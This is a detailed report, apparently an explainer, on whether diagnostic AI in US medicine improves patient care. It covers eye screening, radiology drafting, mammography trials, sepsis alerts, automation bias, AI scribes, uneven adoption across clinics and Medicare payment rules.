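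Suppose an imaging center has room for 100 scans a week and demand for 98. If AI prompts one extra scan for every 20 patients, demand rises to about 103, and the backlog grows every week until the center adds scanning time or doctors order fewer scans. It is more useful to track how many flagged patients completed their follow-up, how many of those needed treatment, and how long everyone else waited than to count the spots that AI finds, because that count would make the center look successful even as the backlog grew.

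Autonomous eye exams have the opposite problem, because they look for only one disease. In the pivotal trial, 6 people with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with possible signs of age-related macular degeneration got a result that wouldn't have sent them to a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. An eye doctor might have noticed these signs during a routine exam. Patients who never saw an eye doctor lose nothing by having the AI exam, but those who give up yearly visits because it is easier lose the chance that a doctor would notice another disease.

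### Making room for the patients AI finds

Under long-standing criteria for screening programs, cited in Retinal Physician, the facilities to diagnose and treat a disease should exist before screening for it begins. England's national eye screening program, launched in 2003, photographs about 2.2 million people with diabetes a year, and more than 80% of those invited take part. By 2009–10, diabetic retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults in England, for the first time in at least five decades.

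People graded those photographs, so the result can't be credited to AI, and better diabetes care may have contributed. The program had a system for inviting patients, checking the results and sending those with disease to treatment. The United States has no national program of this kind, so a clinic that buys a camera has to arrange the follow-up itself.

Clinics can also reduce unnecessary referrals by using a second AI tool to check a scan of the retina's layers, according to HealthDay's *AI OCT Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026). In a randomized trial of 276 patients with suspected macular edema, this approach was no worse than standard practice. Adding such a scan between the camera and the specialist could remove some of the 74 false alarms in the example, but the patient would need access to another machine.

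A trial that began in February 2026 could fill part of the gap in the US evidence. It is due to enroll 1,700 patients at four primary care clinics and measure both eye screening and follow-up care, according to the trial directory Syfrah. To show whether patients benefit, researchers would also need to record who received treatment, how long they waited and whether waits changed for the specialists' other patients.

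## Whether AI decision support improves care or only speeds it up

Unlike the autonomous eye exams, most diagnostic AI assists a clinician, who may become faster, more accurate or both. Patients benefit only if better or earlier treatment follows. A woman gains little from a quick report if she then waits two months for a biopsy, and a correct alert doesn't help a patient if no nurse is free to respond.

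Most studies of these tools measure only speed or accuracy. The main exception is a large Swedish mammography trial that followed women long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed.

### Drafting X-ray reports

At Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, AI drafts a report within seconds of an X-ray. The radiologist checks the draft against the image and edits it, much as they would a trainee's. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 reports that began as AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they first used the tool. The average time per report fell from 189 seconds to 160, or 15.5%, though the true saving could be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Times didn't change significantly among radiologists who didn't use the drafts.

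Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the X-rays without knowing which reports had begun as AI drafts, and rated the two kinds of report about equally accurate. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports written with AI and 16 of those written without it. The drafts saved time without measurably raising or lowering quality. But a sample of 400 AI-assisted reports is too small to rule out rare but serious errors, and the study didn't measure what happened to the patients.

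The radiologists seem to have read the drafts before signing them. Their edits amounted to 31% of the draft's length in a typical chest report and 63% in a typical report on other X-rays.

AI drafts may help less experienced radiologists more than experienced ones. In a prospective study outside the United States, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who started from AI drafts averaged a quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. A senior radiologist revised every report before anyone used it, so the difference may not have affected patients.

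At Northwestern's rate, a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays a day would save 49 minutes, enough time to read 18 more. Huang and colleagues calculate that the same work would take about 67 shifts instead of 79. They leave open whether time saved on individual reports raises productivity in the long run. A hospital could use the 12 saved shifts to clear a backlog, or it could employ fewer radiologists.

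### Mammograms in Sweden and the United States

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a process in which AI scored the images first. The AI sent some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two, and marked suspicious areas. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, reports that the AI process reduced the reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

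Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. A better test is the number of interval cancers, those that a mammogram missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be chance, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. But an increase of more than 18% is unlikely, which keeps the result within the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance.

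Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under double reading, and cleared the same share of healthy women. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89). This is good evidence that saving time didn't reduce accuracy. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers found with AI were harmless.

In a British trial, AI replaced the second radiologist without a loss of accuracy and cut human reading by 46%, according to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026).

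US clinics can't expect AI to save as much work as it did in Sweden, where nearly all the work saved was second readings, because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the US. American women also tend to get screened every year instead of every two or three, and many US clinics use digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

The largest US study, ASSURE, tested a process designed for single reading. AI marks the images and rates how suspicious they look. If the radiologist clears a mammogram that the AI rates above a set threshold, a breast imaging specialist reviews it, and the first radiologist makes the final decision. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) compared 208,891 mammograms read this way in late 2022 with 370,692 from before the process began, all from 109 sites in California,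 Delaware, Maryland and New York.

| | MASAI (Sweden) | ASSURE (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings per mammogram, before AI | 2 | 1 |
| Human readings per mammogram, with AI | About 1.1 | About 1.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | 5.0 and 6.4 | 4.6 and 5.6 |
| Women called back for more tests, without and with AI | 2.0% and 2.2% | 10.6% and 11.1% |
| Comparison | Random assignment | Before and after |

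The Swedish callback rates come from an earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women, and the number of readings is an estimate based on the change in workload.

AI reduced the amount of human reading per mammogram in Sweden and slightly increased it in the United States, leaving the two systems with about the same amount. For every 100,000 American women, the ASSURE process would find about 99 more cancers, but it would also require about 600 more callbacks and 8,000 specialist reviews. That is one extra cancer for every six extra callbacks, compared with the usual one in 23. This improves accuracy but adds to the demand for radiologists and follow-up appointments.

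The ASSURE results are less reliable than the Swedish ones. Seven of the nine authors work for DeepHealth, which makes the software. Women screened in late 2022 may have differed from those screened a year earlier, when the pandemic was still disrupting care, but the gain remained after adjusting for age, race, breast density and the radiologist. The study counted callbacks and cancers found, but not interval cancers.

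A US clinic could cut its reading workload by 44% only if software cleared many mammograms without a radiologist looking at them, which none of these studies tested.

According to UCLA Health, a US trial called PRISM aims to include about 400,000 mammograms at six medical centers over two years. To give a cleaner comparison, it randomly assigns each mammogram to be read with or without AI.

### Whether patients got their results sooner

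The final MASAI paper's lead author said that using AI to free radiologists for other work "might shorten the waiting times for patients" (AJMC, 2026). The trial didn't test this, and an experiment at a safety-net hospital suggests that reading time is often a small part of the wait.

In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) used software that analyzes a woman's mammogram to estimate her risk of breast cancer over the next year. On certain days, the hospital offered the women at highest risk an immediate reading and, if they needed more images, a same-day appointment. The researchers compared the 100 women who accepted with 410 high-risk women who came on other days.

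| Median time from the mammogram | Fast track | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| To the screening result | 13 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| To the end of further imaging, for women who needed it | 1.3 hours | 35.5 days |
| To a biopsy, for women who needed one | 20 days | 59 days |

The women on other days typically had a result within hours and then waited five weeks for the next appointment. Instant AI readings alone would have saved them about three hours. The fast track worked because the hospital reserved same-day appointments for a small group and used AI to choose who got them. Waits for everyone else didn't change significantly.

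Six of the 100 women had cancer, so the most important comparison is based on very few cases. The software flagged only 17 of the 25 cancers that screening found during the study, so the other eight women would have had the ordinary wait. Radiologists called back 31% of the fast-track women, compared with 21.5% of high-risk women on other days. Chung and colleagues think this may be partly because the radiologists knew these women were at high risk and still in the building.

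A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, can kill within hours, so minutes can matter. Several AI products find scans that seem to show a clot and move them to the top of the radiologist's list. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied one of these products at an academic hospital. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 69 minutes to 47. On nights and weekends it hardly changed, from 45 minutes to 42.

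The difference makes sense because the software only changes the order of the list. During working hours a new scan arrived about every two minutes, so patients with clots had a line to skip, while at quieter times the line was shorter. Moving one patient up makes others wait slightly longer, but the added delay is small here because clots appeared in only about 0.3% of all the scans these radiologists read. The 22-minute gain is uncertain because the researchers had to drop almost a third of the lung scans, which had impossible recorded times.

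Another large academic health system saw no such gain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 lung scans from before and after the health system introduced similar software. The average time from a doctor's order to a diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours. For patients with clots, whose diagnosis the tool was meant to speed up, it rose from 3.2 hours to 3.6. Death rates after 30 days, 90 days and a year stayed roughly the same.

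The number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 a month to 10.4, while the total number of scans rose by only 16%. About 40% fewer radiologists must have been reading them in a typical month, so the increase probably came from concentrating the work among fewer people rather than from a higher quota. Ten scans a month is a very small part of a radiologist's job, so the figures don't show whether anyone's total workload went up.

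Nationally, the time between a Medicare patient's outpatient scan and its interpretation rose 27% in 2024 and 177% over ten years, with nearly all of the increase since 2022, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). The study behind these figures didn't compare radiologists with and without AI, so delays might have grown even more without it. But AI hasn't yet offset the shortage of radiologists and the growth in scans.

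Payment may influence which scans radiologists read first. In 2024, turnaround times rose by 35% for X-rays and by less than 5% for MRI. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* reports that the researchers think it logical that radiologists put MRI and CT scans first, partly because these earn more RVUs. A tool that shortens X-ray reporting time by 15.5% raises the pay per minute for that work by about 18%. This could make radiologists less likely to leave X-rays until last, though nobody has tested this.

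Evidence that employers have raised quotas is mostly anecdotal. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) describes growing expectations that radiologists will read more images in less time. Andrew Moriarity, president of a radiology group in Michigan, uses AI and considers himself an optimist about it, but he says that false positives and invented findings add to his work: "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI." If managers raise targets because they assume AI saves time, radiologists like Moriarity will have less time to check its output.

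### Sepsis alerts and the staff who answer them

Early antibiotics can save patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, built a model that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when someone seems to be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before anyone outside the company had tested it.

In 2021, an independent evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Sánchez reports that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. The doctors and nurses using it hadn't realized how badly it performed, because they saw one alert at a time and couldn't count the cases it missed.

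At those rates, 1,000 hospital stays would include about 66 patients with sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them, miss 44, and raise 159 false alarms. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff would spend about 30 hours to reach 22 patients, some of whom they may already be treating.

The number of patients an alert can help is roughly:

patients with sepsis × share flagged × share not yet treated × share answered in time

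If half of the 22 flagged patients aren't yet receiving treatment and staff answer 60% of alerts in time, the alert could help six or seven people. A more sensitive version that flagged twice as many patients with sepsis would help no more of them if the extra alerts halved the share that staff answered in time. Adding a nurse to respond to alerts could do as much good as improving the software.

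A 2022 study of another system, TREWS, supports the idea that response matters, because patients had better outcomes when clinicians responded promptly to its alerts. This doesn't prove that the prompt responses caused the better outcomes. Staff may respond faster when a ward is quiet or when a patient's symptoms are obvious, and either could lead to better care without the software. To separate these effects, hospitals would have to introduce alerts at random times or on random wards and compare outcomes for all the patients, including those whose alerts went unanswered.

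The 2021 figures come from one version of Epic's model at one health system, so a hospital can't use them to judge how well its current software works. It could find out by counting missed cases and false alarms and timing responses to its own alerts.

Alerts seem to work better when they are rare and go to a team that is ready to act. In a randomized trial at four stroke centers, software detected blocked brain arteries on scans and sent a group message to the treatment team. Sánchez reports that doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner. The trial included only 243 treated patients, too few to show whether they recovered better.

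Northwestern also tested whether its drafting software could flag unexpected collapsed lungs. Over about 80 days, the software raised 78 alerts, and 72% were correct. Clinicians didn't see the alerts during the test, so the alerts couldn't affect treatment. But Huang and colleagues describe a patient whom the emergency department sent home with a large collapsed lung and had to call back six hours later. If someone reads it, an alert that arrives within half a minute could prevent such a discharge.

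### When the software is wrong

Skeptics argue that clinicians will check assistive AI less carefully as employers use it to raise volume, because a radiologist with more scans to read has less time to question each result. This argument holds only if people follow wrong advice from software and do so more under time pressure.

The first claim has good experimental support. In a study that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

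Real products are wrong much less often than that, and the ratings had no consequences for patients. In another experiment, doctors given wrong advice did about as badly when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. The problem may therefore be how people take advice in general, which could also affect a second human reader.

Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in England's National Health Service looked at 60 mammograms with and without AI marks. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the marks to 39% with them. The researchers had chosen an unusually large number of cases that the AI got wrong. In the MASAI trial, where radiologists saw an ordinary mix of cases, the AI group still caught more cancers overall. Automation bias can lead to missed diagnoses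 for some patients even when the tool improves the average result.

Evidence for the second claim is much weaker. These experiments varied the advice but not the time readers had to consider it. The closest real-world evidence comes from the lung-clot software. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell whether the radiologists learned when to trust the software or stopped questioning it. Scan volume also grew over the same period, and the company improved the display. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them, so habit may matter as much as workload.

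Researchers could test the effect of time pressure by planting known errors in practice cases and randomly giving radiologists longer or shorter lists. If the radiologists with longer lists missed more of the errors, a hospital would know how much a higher quota reduces accuracy.

### Whether doctors lose skills

A clinician who relies on AI may also perform worse without it. The main evidence comes from four colonoscopy centers in Poland that introduced software to highlight adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the software was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, that rate was 22.4% for the colonoscopies they did without the software.

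This 2025 study raises concern about lasting skill loss but doesn't prove it. Patients may have differed between the two periods, especially if doctors used the software for only some kinds of patients. Sánchez also notes that three months is a short time and that the study can't show why the rate fell.

In two randomized trials, the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 14.4 and 8.8 percentage points. If a clinic saw these gains with the software on and the six-point loss seen in Poland with it off, overall detection would rise as long as doctors used the software in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. Any loss would most affect patients whose doctor trained with the software but works somewhere without it, or whose colonoscopy takes place when the system is down. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and the trials didn't measure whether finding them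 prevented cancer.

### From the primary care note to treatment

An AI scribe's fuller note could improve care by reminding the doctor of a symptom that needs attention. Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, looked for this effect in 20,302 annual checkups in eastern Massachusetts. A language model scored how severe the psychiatric symptoms in each note appeared. The scores were highest in notes by AI scribes, even though human scribes wrote longer notes.

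The fuller record didn't lead to more treatment. Doctors diagnosed depression, prescribed an antidepressant or made a mental health referral in 14% of visits with an AI scribe and 17% of visits without one during the same period. After adjustment, the odds of any of these were 17% lower with a scribe (95% confidence interval 5% to 28%). Most of the gap came from recorded diagnoses, while prescriptions and referrals didn't differ significantly.

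Castro and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less active when software writes the note, as pilots can with an autopilot. That is possible, but patients seen with an AI scribe were also less likely to have had a recent depression diagnosis (17% compared with 20%), which strongly predicts another one. The researchers adjusted for this but couldn't account for differences between doctors. Most patients also had very few symptoms on a standard questionnaire, so leaving them untreated may have been correct. The study can't show whether anyone got worse, but it does give reason not to assume that better notes lead to better care or that fuller notes always produce more diagnoses.

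Diagnostic software can also give correct answers that doctors don't use. In a randomized trial, 50 doctors in internal, family and emergency medicine worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with ordinary reference materials scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Newer models are far more capable, but that won't help much if doctors ignore their correct answers.

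Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to make them question its wrong answers. In another randomized trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model on six written cases. Those whose advice contained serious planted errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had none. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

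Sánchez offers a plausible explanation for why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one.

Treating high blood pressure is more like reading a mammogram, because the doctor can check a suggested dose change against a list of readings. That may help explain why assistive software lowered blood pressure in the randomized trials that the Peterson Health Technology Institute cites. Lower blood pressure reduces the risk of stroke, so those trials are better evidence about patients' health than a faster report or a higher score on a written case.

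## Which patients and places get the tools

An AI tool can widen access only if it reaches clinics that treat people who lack care. Many of those people live outside cities, have Medicaid or no insurance, or can't afford the bill. In the early years, places with academic hospitals were much more likely than others to have insurance claims for AI diagnostic tools. Ambient scribes have since spread more evenly, though rural hospitals and safety-net clinics have been slower to adopt AI.

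### Where insurers get bills for AI

The best early data on the use of these tools come from *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2023), a search of 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes specific to AI. Of the 16 AI procedures with such codes, twelve had fewer than 1,000 claims. Only two had more than 10,000: the estimation of blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan (67,306) and the autonomous diabetic eye exam (15,097).

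| Zip code has | Share with an AI claim, if yes | Share with an AI claim, if no | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An academic hospital | 71% | 9% | 17 |
| A metropolitan location | 14% | 3% | 5.25 |
| Median household income above $100,000 | 18% | 9% | 1.45 |

A zip code counted if it had at least one AI claim, so one with a large hospital would qualify more easily than one with a small clinic, even if both used AI at the same rate. Comparing AI claims with other medical claims partly corrects for this. Metropolitan areas made up 89% of the zip codes with AI claims and 87% of those in a random sample of other claims, so AI use was only slightly more urban than medical care in general. The income gap was larger, at 32% compared with 17%. The data came mostly from commercial insurance, so they show little about people on Medicaid.

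Few patients anywhere received AI services. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, found that insurers paid for AI software for 8,272 of about 16 million adults between 2018 and 2023, or roughly one in 1,900.

The number of people receiving AI services in Medicare rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023, according to *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, an analysis by the law and consulting firm Manatt. The 2023 rate ranged from 136 per million members in Vermont to nearly 13,000 in Minnesota, where the Mayo Clinic was probably running a large trial of AI that reads heart tracings. South Dakota, Iowa and Oklahoma were also near the top, while Rhode Island and New Hampshire were near the bottom. A largely rural state can therefore have high use, perhaps because one big health system adopts a tool.

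The autonomous eye exam should suit places without eye specialists, but few clinics bill for it, even though it has had its own billing code since 2021. Judging by its rank in Manatt's data, it had reached fewer than 40,000 people in Medicare by the end of 2023. In another set of US claims, the exam accounted for 3,440 of 154,136 claims for diabetic eye imaging, or about 2%, according to Eyes On Eyecare (2025). Ophthalmology Times describes a study in which fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had eye imaging of any kind. Claims data omit clinics that do the exam without billing for it, which may include many safety-net clinics.

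### Hospitals and health centers

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers 2,784 hospitals that use Epic's electronic records. By June 2025, 62.6% of them belonged to a health system that had adopted an ambient scribe or was installing one. The figures in the table are based on this paper and are adjusted for other differences between hospitals.

| Hospital | Share with an ambient scribe |
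|---|---|
| Metropolitan | 64.7% |
| Not metropolitan | 54.3% |
| Highest quarter of operating margins | 67.6% |
| Lowest quarter of operating margins | 58.0% |
| Serves a large share of low-income patients | 64.3% |
| Other hospitals | 57.8% |
| Nonprofit | 70.2% |
| Government | 45.0% |
| For-profit | 28.8% |

Richer and urban hospitals were more likely to have a scribe, but only by about ten percentage points. Hospitals with many low-income patients were also more likely than others to have one. The low rate among for-profit hospitals is surprising if hospitals buy scribes mainly to bill more, though a few large chains could account for it.

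The real gaps may be wider, because the study leaves out the 58% of hospitals that don't use Epic. It also counts every hospital in an adopting system as an adopter, even if only some of them have the scribe. Predictive AI estimates risks such as a patient getting worse. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

Federally qualified health centers, the main kind of safety-net clinic, treat more than 32 million people. In a summer 2024 survey answered by 349 of about 1,500 centers, 19% used generative AI, such as scribes and chatbots, and another 33% planned to within a year (Hurlbert and Flowers, 2025, *Health Information Technology and Data Needs Assessment*). Among hospitals surveyed in 2024, 31.5% used generative AI in their electronic records and 24.7% planned to (Becker's Hospital Review, *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative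 AI by end of 2025*).

If everyone had carried out their plans to adopt the technology, about half of each group would have had it by late 2025. The gap between the groups would then amount to a delay of about a year, but some may not have been able to pay for what they planned.

### What it costs to start

In the health center survey, 81% called the expense of AI tools a major challenge and 16% a minor one. The National Association of Community Health Centers told the federal government that some centers struggle to afford the monthly fees for AI scribes (*AI Action Plan RFI*, 2025). Most centers have no surplus to invest. Their revenue in 2024 was on average 2.1% below their costs, according to *Community Health Centers*, from George Washington University's Geiger Gibson Program.

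A camera for AI eye exams can cost up to $20,000, Harvard Public Health reports. A clinic also has to connect the software to its records. That took about a year at Stanford, according to Fortune (2024), and few clinics have a technical staff like Stanford's.

How quickly a clinic recovers the cost of the camera depends on who insures its patients. Wu and colleagues found that the insurer Anthem paid a median of $127.81 for the exam in California and New York, while Medicare's national rate in 2023 was $45.75.

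| Who pays for the exam | Payment per exam | Exams needed to cover a $20,000 camera |
|---|---|---|
| Anthem | $127.81 | 157 |
| Medicare, under fee-for-service | $45.75 | 438 |
| An insurer whose flat visit rate includes the exam | Nothing extra | No number is enough |

Software fees and staff time would raise these numbers. A clinic with mostly privately insured patients might recover the cost in months, but a clinic in the last row would need a grant or savings elsewhere.

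### A flat rate for each visit

Many health centers are close to that last row. Medicare pays them a set rate per visit for a typical bundle of services, and the rate doesn't rise with the patient's complexity or the intensity of the service, according to the billing guide CodingIntel. The 2026 rate is $207.72 before local adjustment, according to a worked example from the billing firm ASP-RCM Solutions. If the rate includes an AI eye exam added to a checkup, the center still receives $207.72 and bears the cost of the exam.

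Medicaid's rules matter more, since only 11% of health center patients are 65 or older. Oregon's Medicaid program, for example, doesn't count imaging or laboratory tests as visits (*Procedures excluded from Prospective Payment System encounter reimbursement*, 2025). A clinic there therefore receives no visit payment for a patient who comes in only for a scan, whether or not AI reads it.

The flat rate creates better incentives for using scribes. A fuller note doesn't raise the payment, so the center has little reason to use a scribe to bill at higher levels. Each additional visit brings in $207.72, more than twice what an ordinary practice gets for a level 3 visit, though the money has to cover a wider bundle of services. A new patient's visit brings in 34% more, or about $279. A health center that saves time with AI therefore has a financial reason to see new patients from its waiting list,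 whereas an ordinary practice earns more per minute from follow-ups than from new patients.

Medicare has also been adding care management services that health centers can bill outside the visit rate, according to Foley & Lardner's *FQHCs*. But a billing code doesn't guarantee payment. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* reports that Medicare denied 52.6% of the AI services that radiologists billed from 2018 to 2023. The researchers couldn't tell why. Independent clinics accounted for only 254 of the 39,535 services Medicare paid for. A small clinic may decide not to try, because it is less able than a large hospital to absorb denials while it learns the rules.

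### Nobody to check the software

Only 32% of health centers in the Hurlbert and Flowers survey said they had enough resources to evaluate predictive AI. The median center had the equivalent of two full-time technology workers in 2023, and those workers also have to keep the records system running. NACHC says centers also lack clear criteria for judging products.

The same tool can work well in one clinic and badly in another. For example, a center that doesn't track how many of its eye images are unreadable could send hundreds of people to a specialist unnecessarily without realizing it.

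Health centers seem willing to share the work of evaluating models. In the survey, 81% were at least somewhat comfortable using a model that an outside nonprofit had evaluated. Outside evaluation would spare each center from repeating the main accuracy tests, though someone on site would still have to count local failures.

### Where manufacturers spend their money

Makers of AI devices paid nearly $60 million to about 46,000 doctors from 2017 to 2023, according to an analysis by Alon Bergman, Kaustav Shah and a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania. Penn LDI reports that more of the money went to doctors at large, urban teaching hospitals. Earlier research found that doctors are more likely to use devices from companies that pay them, so these payments could widen the gap between academic hospitals and others.

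Company payments to doctors probably affect which patients and places get AI tools less than cost or insurance payment rules do. The payments averaged about $1,300 per doctor over seven years, and cardiologists received the most. Companies may pay academic doctors because those doctors already use and study new devices. Shah says the researchers don't know how the payments affected the use of AI, and their data exclude AI scribes, which the FDA doesn't regulate as devices.

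### When patients pay for the AI

Insurance doesn't always cover AI, and some providers charge patients directly. In 2023, the imaging company RadNet began offering women an AI reading of their mammogram for $60 out of pocket, according to Wu and colleagues. Women who didn't pay still got the ordinary reading.

A $60 fee is low for someone with a good income, but many people already skip care because of smaller bills. The benefit of paying it is also unclear. In the ASSURE study, AI combined with a specialist's review found about one more cancer per 1,000 women. If the paid reading did equally well, 1,000 women would pay $60,000 to find one more cancer, and some of them would also pay for extra tests after a false alarm. If the benefit is real, the fee directs it to women who can spare $60, though those at highest risk may need it more.

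Utah's prescription pilots also charge patients a small fee. Unlike the RadNet fee, which paid for an addition to a radiologist's reading, it pays for a cheaper substitute for a visit, so it could help people with little money.

### Places that found a way

Some safety-net clinics have adopted AI despite these obstacles. Neighborhood Healthcare, which treats nearly 100,000 patients a year in Southern California, gave an AI scribe to all 220 of its clinicians after a four-month pilot (Pennic (2025), in *Nabla Expands Partnership with FQHC Neighborhood Healthcare*). OCHIN, a nonprofit that provides technology to community clinics, helped Signature Health, an Ohio health center with about 30,000 patients, adopt AI to reduce documentation (OCHIN (2026)). These accounts, which come from the scribe's maker and OCHIN, show that health centers can get the tools but do not establish that patients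 wait less.

There is better evidence that eye screening reaches patients, including larger gains among Black and Medicaid patients at Johns Hopkins clinics. Retina Today describes a program that improved screening rates by putting retinal cameras in community health centers. The program has since expanded to more than 20 locations, many of which now use autonomous AI. The first improvement came from having cameras in the clinics rather than from AI, but the software removes the wait for a person to read the images.

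Rural hospitals are also buying small tools for documentation and scheduling instead of replacing whole systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *3 ways rural hospitals are using AI to boost access*. Its examples, which include Central Montana Medical Center and South Dakota-based Sanford Health, come from the American Hospital Association's *Rural Hospitals and the AI Advantage* (2026), a report sponsored by the health care company Homeward Health. These are successful cases chosen for the report, so they don't show what is typical of rural hospitals.

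Federal money could help more rural clinics get these tools. The Rural Health Transformation Program will distribute $50 billion to states from 2026 to 2030, with first-year awards averaging $200 million. AEYE Health's *How rural health organizations can pursue RHTP funding* notes that states can spend the money on technology and chronic disease, categories that could include AI eye exams. One percent of an average first-year award would buy 100 cameras at $20,000 each. AEYE Health, which sells the software, promises that clinics will earn money from every exam after the grant ends, but this isn't true where a flat visit rate covers the exam.

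General-purpose AI may spread fastest because nobody has to buy a camera or get a hospital's approval to use it. Health center clinicians are increasingly turning to AI decision support, some of it on mobile devices, according to a Commonwealth Fund analysis described in Global Relay's *AI clinical decision support gains ground in community health centers*. A nurse practitioner two hours from the nearest specialist can use the same chatbot as a doctor at a teaching hospital. But if clinicians use chatbots on their own, their clinic may not know how often the advice is wrong.

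### AI for the poor and doctors for the rich

Critics fear a two-tier system in which poorer patients get AI and richer ones get clinicians. Software costs less than clinicians, so an insurer or clinic with a tight budget has a reason to offer it first. People with money can pay for a doctor's time, as Jasik predicted. An AI option could also weaken the case for raising Medicaid's fees or training more doctors, since officials could say that everyone already has access to care.

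Sandle (2026), in *AI and healthcare*, suggests that whether AI brings expertise to more people may matter more than whether it is "economy-class medicine." For many patients, the alternative to AI is no care. Few dermatologists accept Medicaid, and most of the young people referred for an ordinary exam in the ACCESS eye trial didn't get one.

The cheaper option isn't always worse. The autonomous eye exam detected a larger share of disease cases in its pivotal trial than ophthalmologists did in earlier studies.

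This reply is convincing when AI adds a service that patients didn't have. It fails when a clinic uses AI to replace a clinician, because patients would otherwise have kept seeing that clinician. It is also weaker when the software finds a problem it can't treat, since a Medicaid patient whose mole is flagged by a chatbot still needs a dermatologist who accepts Medicaid.

Insurance claims so far show more use of AI devices in wealthier areas, which also have more doctors, because most of these tools supplement a clinician's work. Critics fear a different inequality, in which poor patients get only software. That is more likely to come from chatbots and autonomous care, which rarely appear in claims. Researchers could test for it by comparing patients with the same symptoms but different insurance, before and after a clinic adopts AI. If Medicaid patients saw clinicians less often while privately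 insured patients saw them as much as before, the critics would be right about that clinic, even if its total number of patients rose.

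## How Medicare is changing what it pays for AI

A clinic that wants to treat people who now go without care has to earn enough to do so. Medicare also affects what clinics earn from other patients, because many private insurers base their prices on Medicare's. In 2026, CMS began paying for some chronic care partly based on results. It also proposed a payment category for diagnostic software, cut doctors' fees for 2027 and put off a plan to stop paying for some remote monitoring.

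### A yearly payment tied to results

Medicare's ACCESS model is a voluntary ten-year test of paying for technology-supported care of chronic conditions (Waltuch and Wong, 2025, *CMMI Launches Voluntary Payment Model for Qualifying Chronic Conditions with Tech-Enabled Care*). It began on July 5, 2026, and covers people in traditional Medicare but not those in private Medicare Advantage plans. CMS (2025) argued that patients had limited access to this kind of care because payment had not kept pace with it.

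Organizations enrolled in Medicare can take part, and patients can sign up with one directly, without a doctor's referral. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the terms through 2027. The table shows the most an organization can receive per patient.

| Conditions | First year | Later years | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic problems, such as high blood pressure or prediabetes | $360 | $180 | Systolic blood pressure below 130 or down by 15, plus targets for weight and, where relevant, cholesterol and blood sugar |
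| More advanced problems, such as diabetes, kidney disease or heart disease | $420 | $210 | Similar targets, with stricter cholesterol control for people with heart disease |
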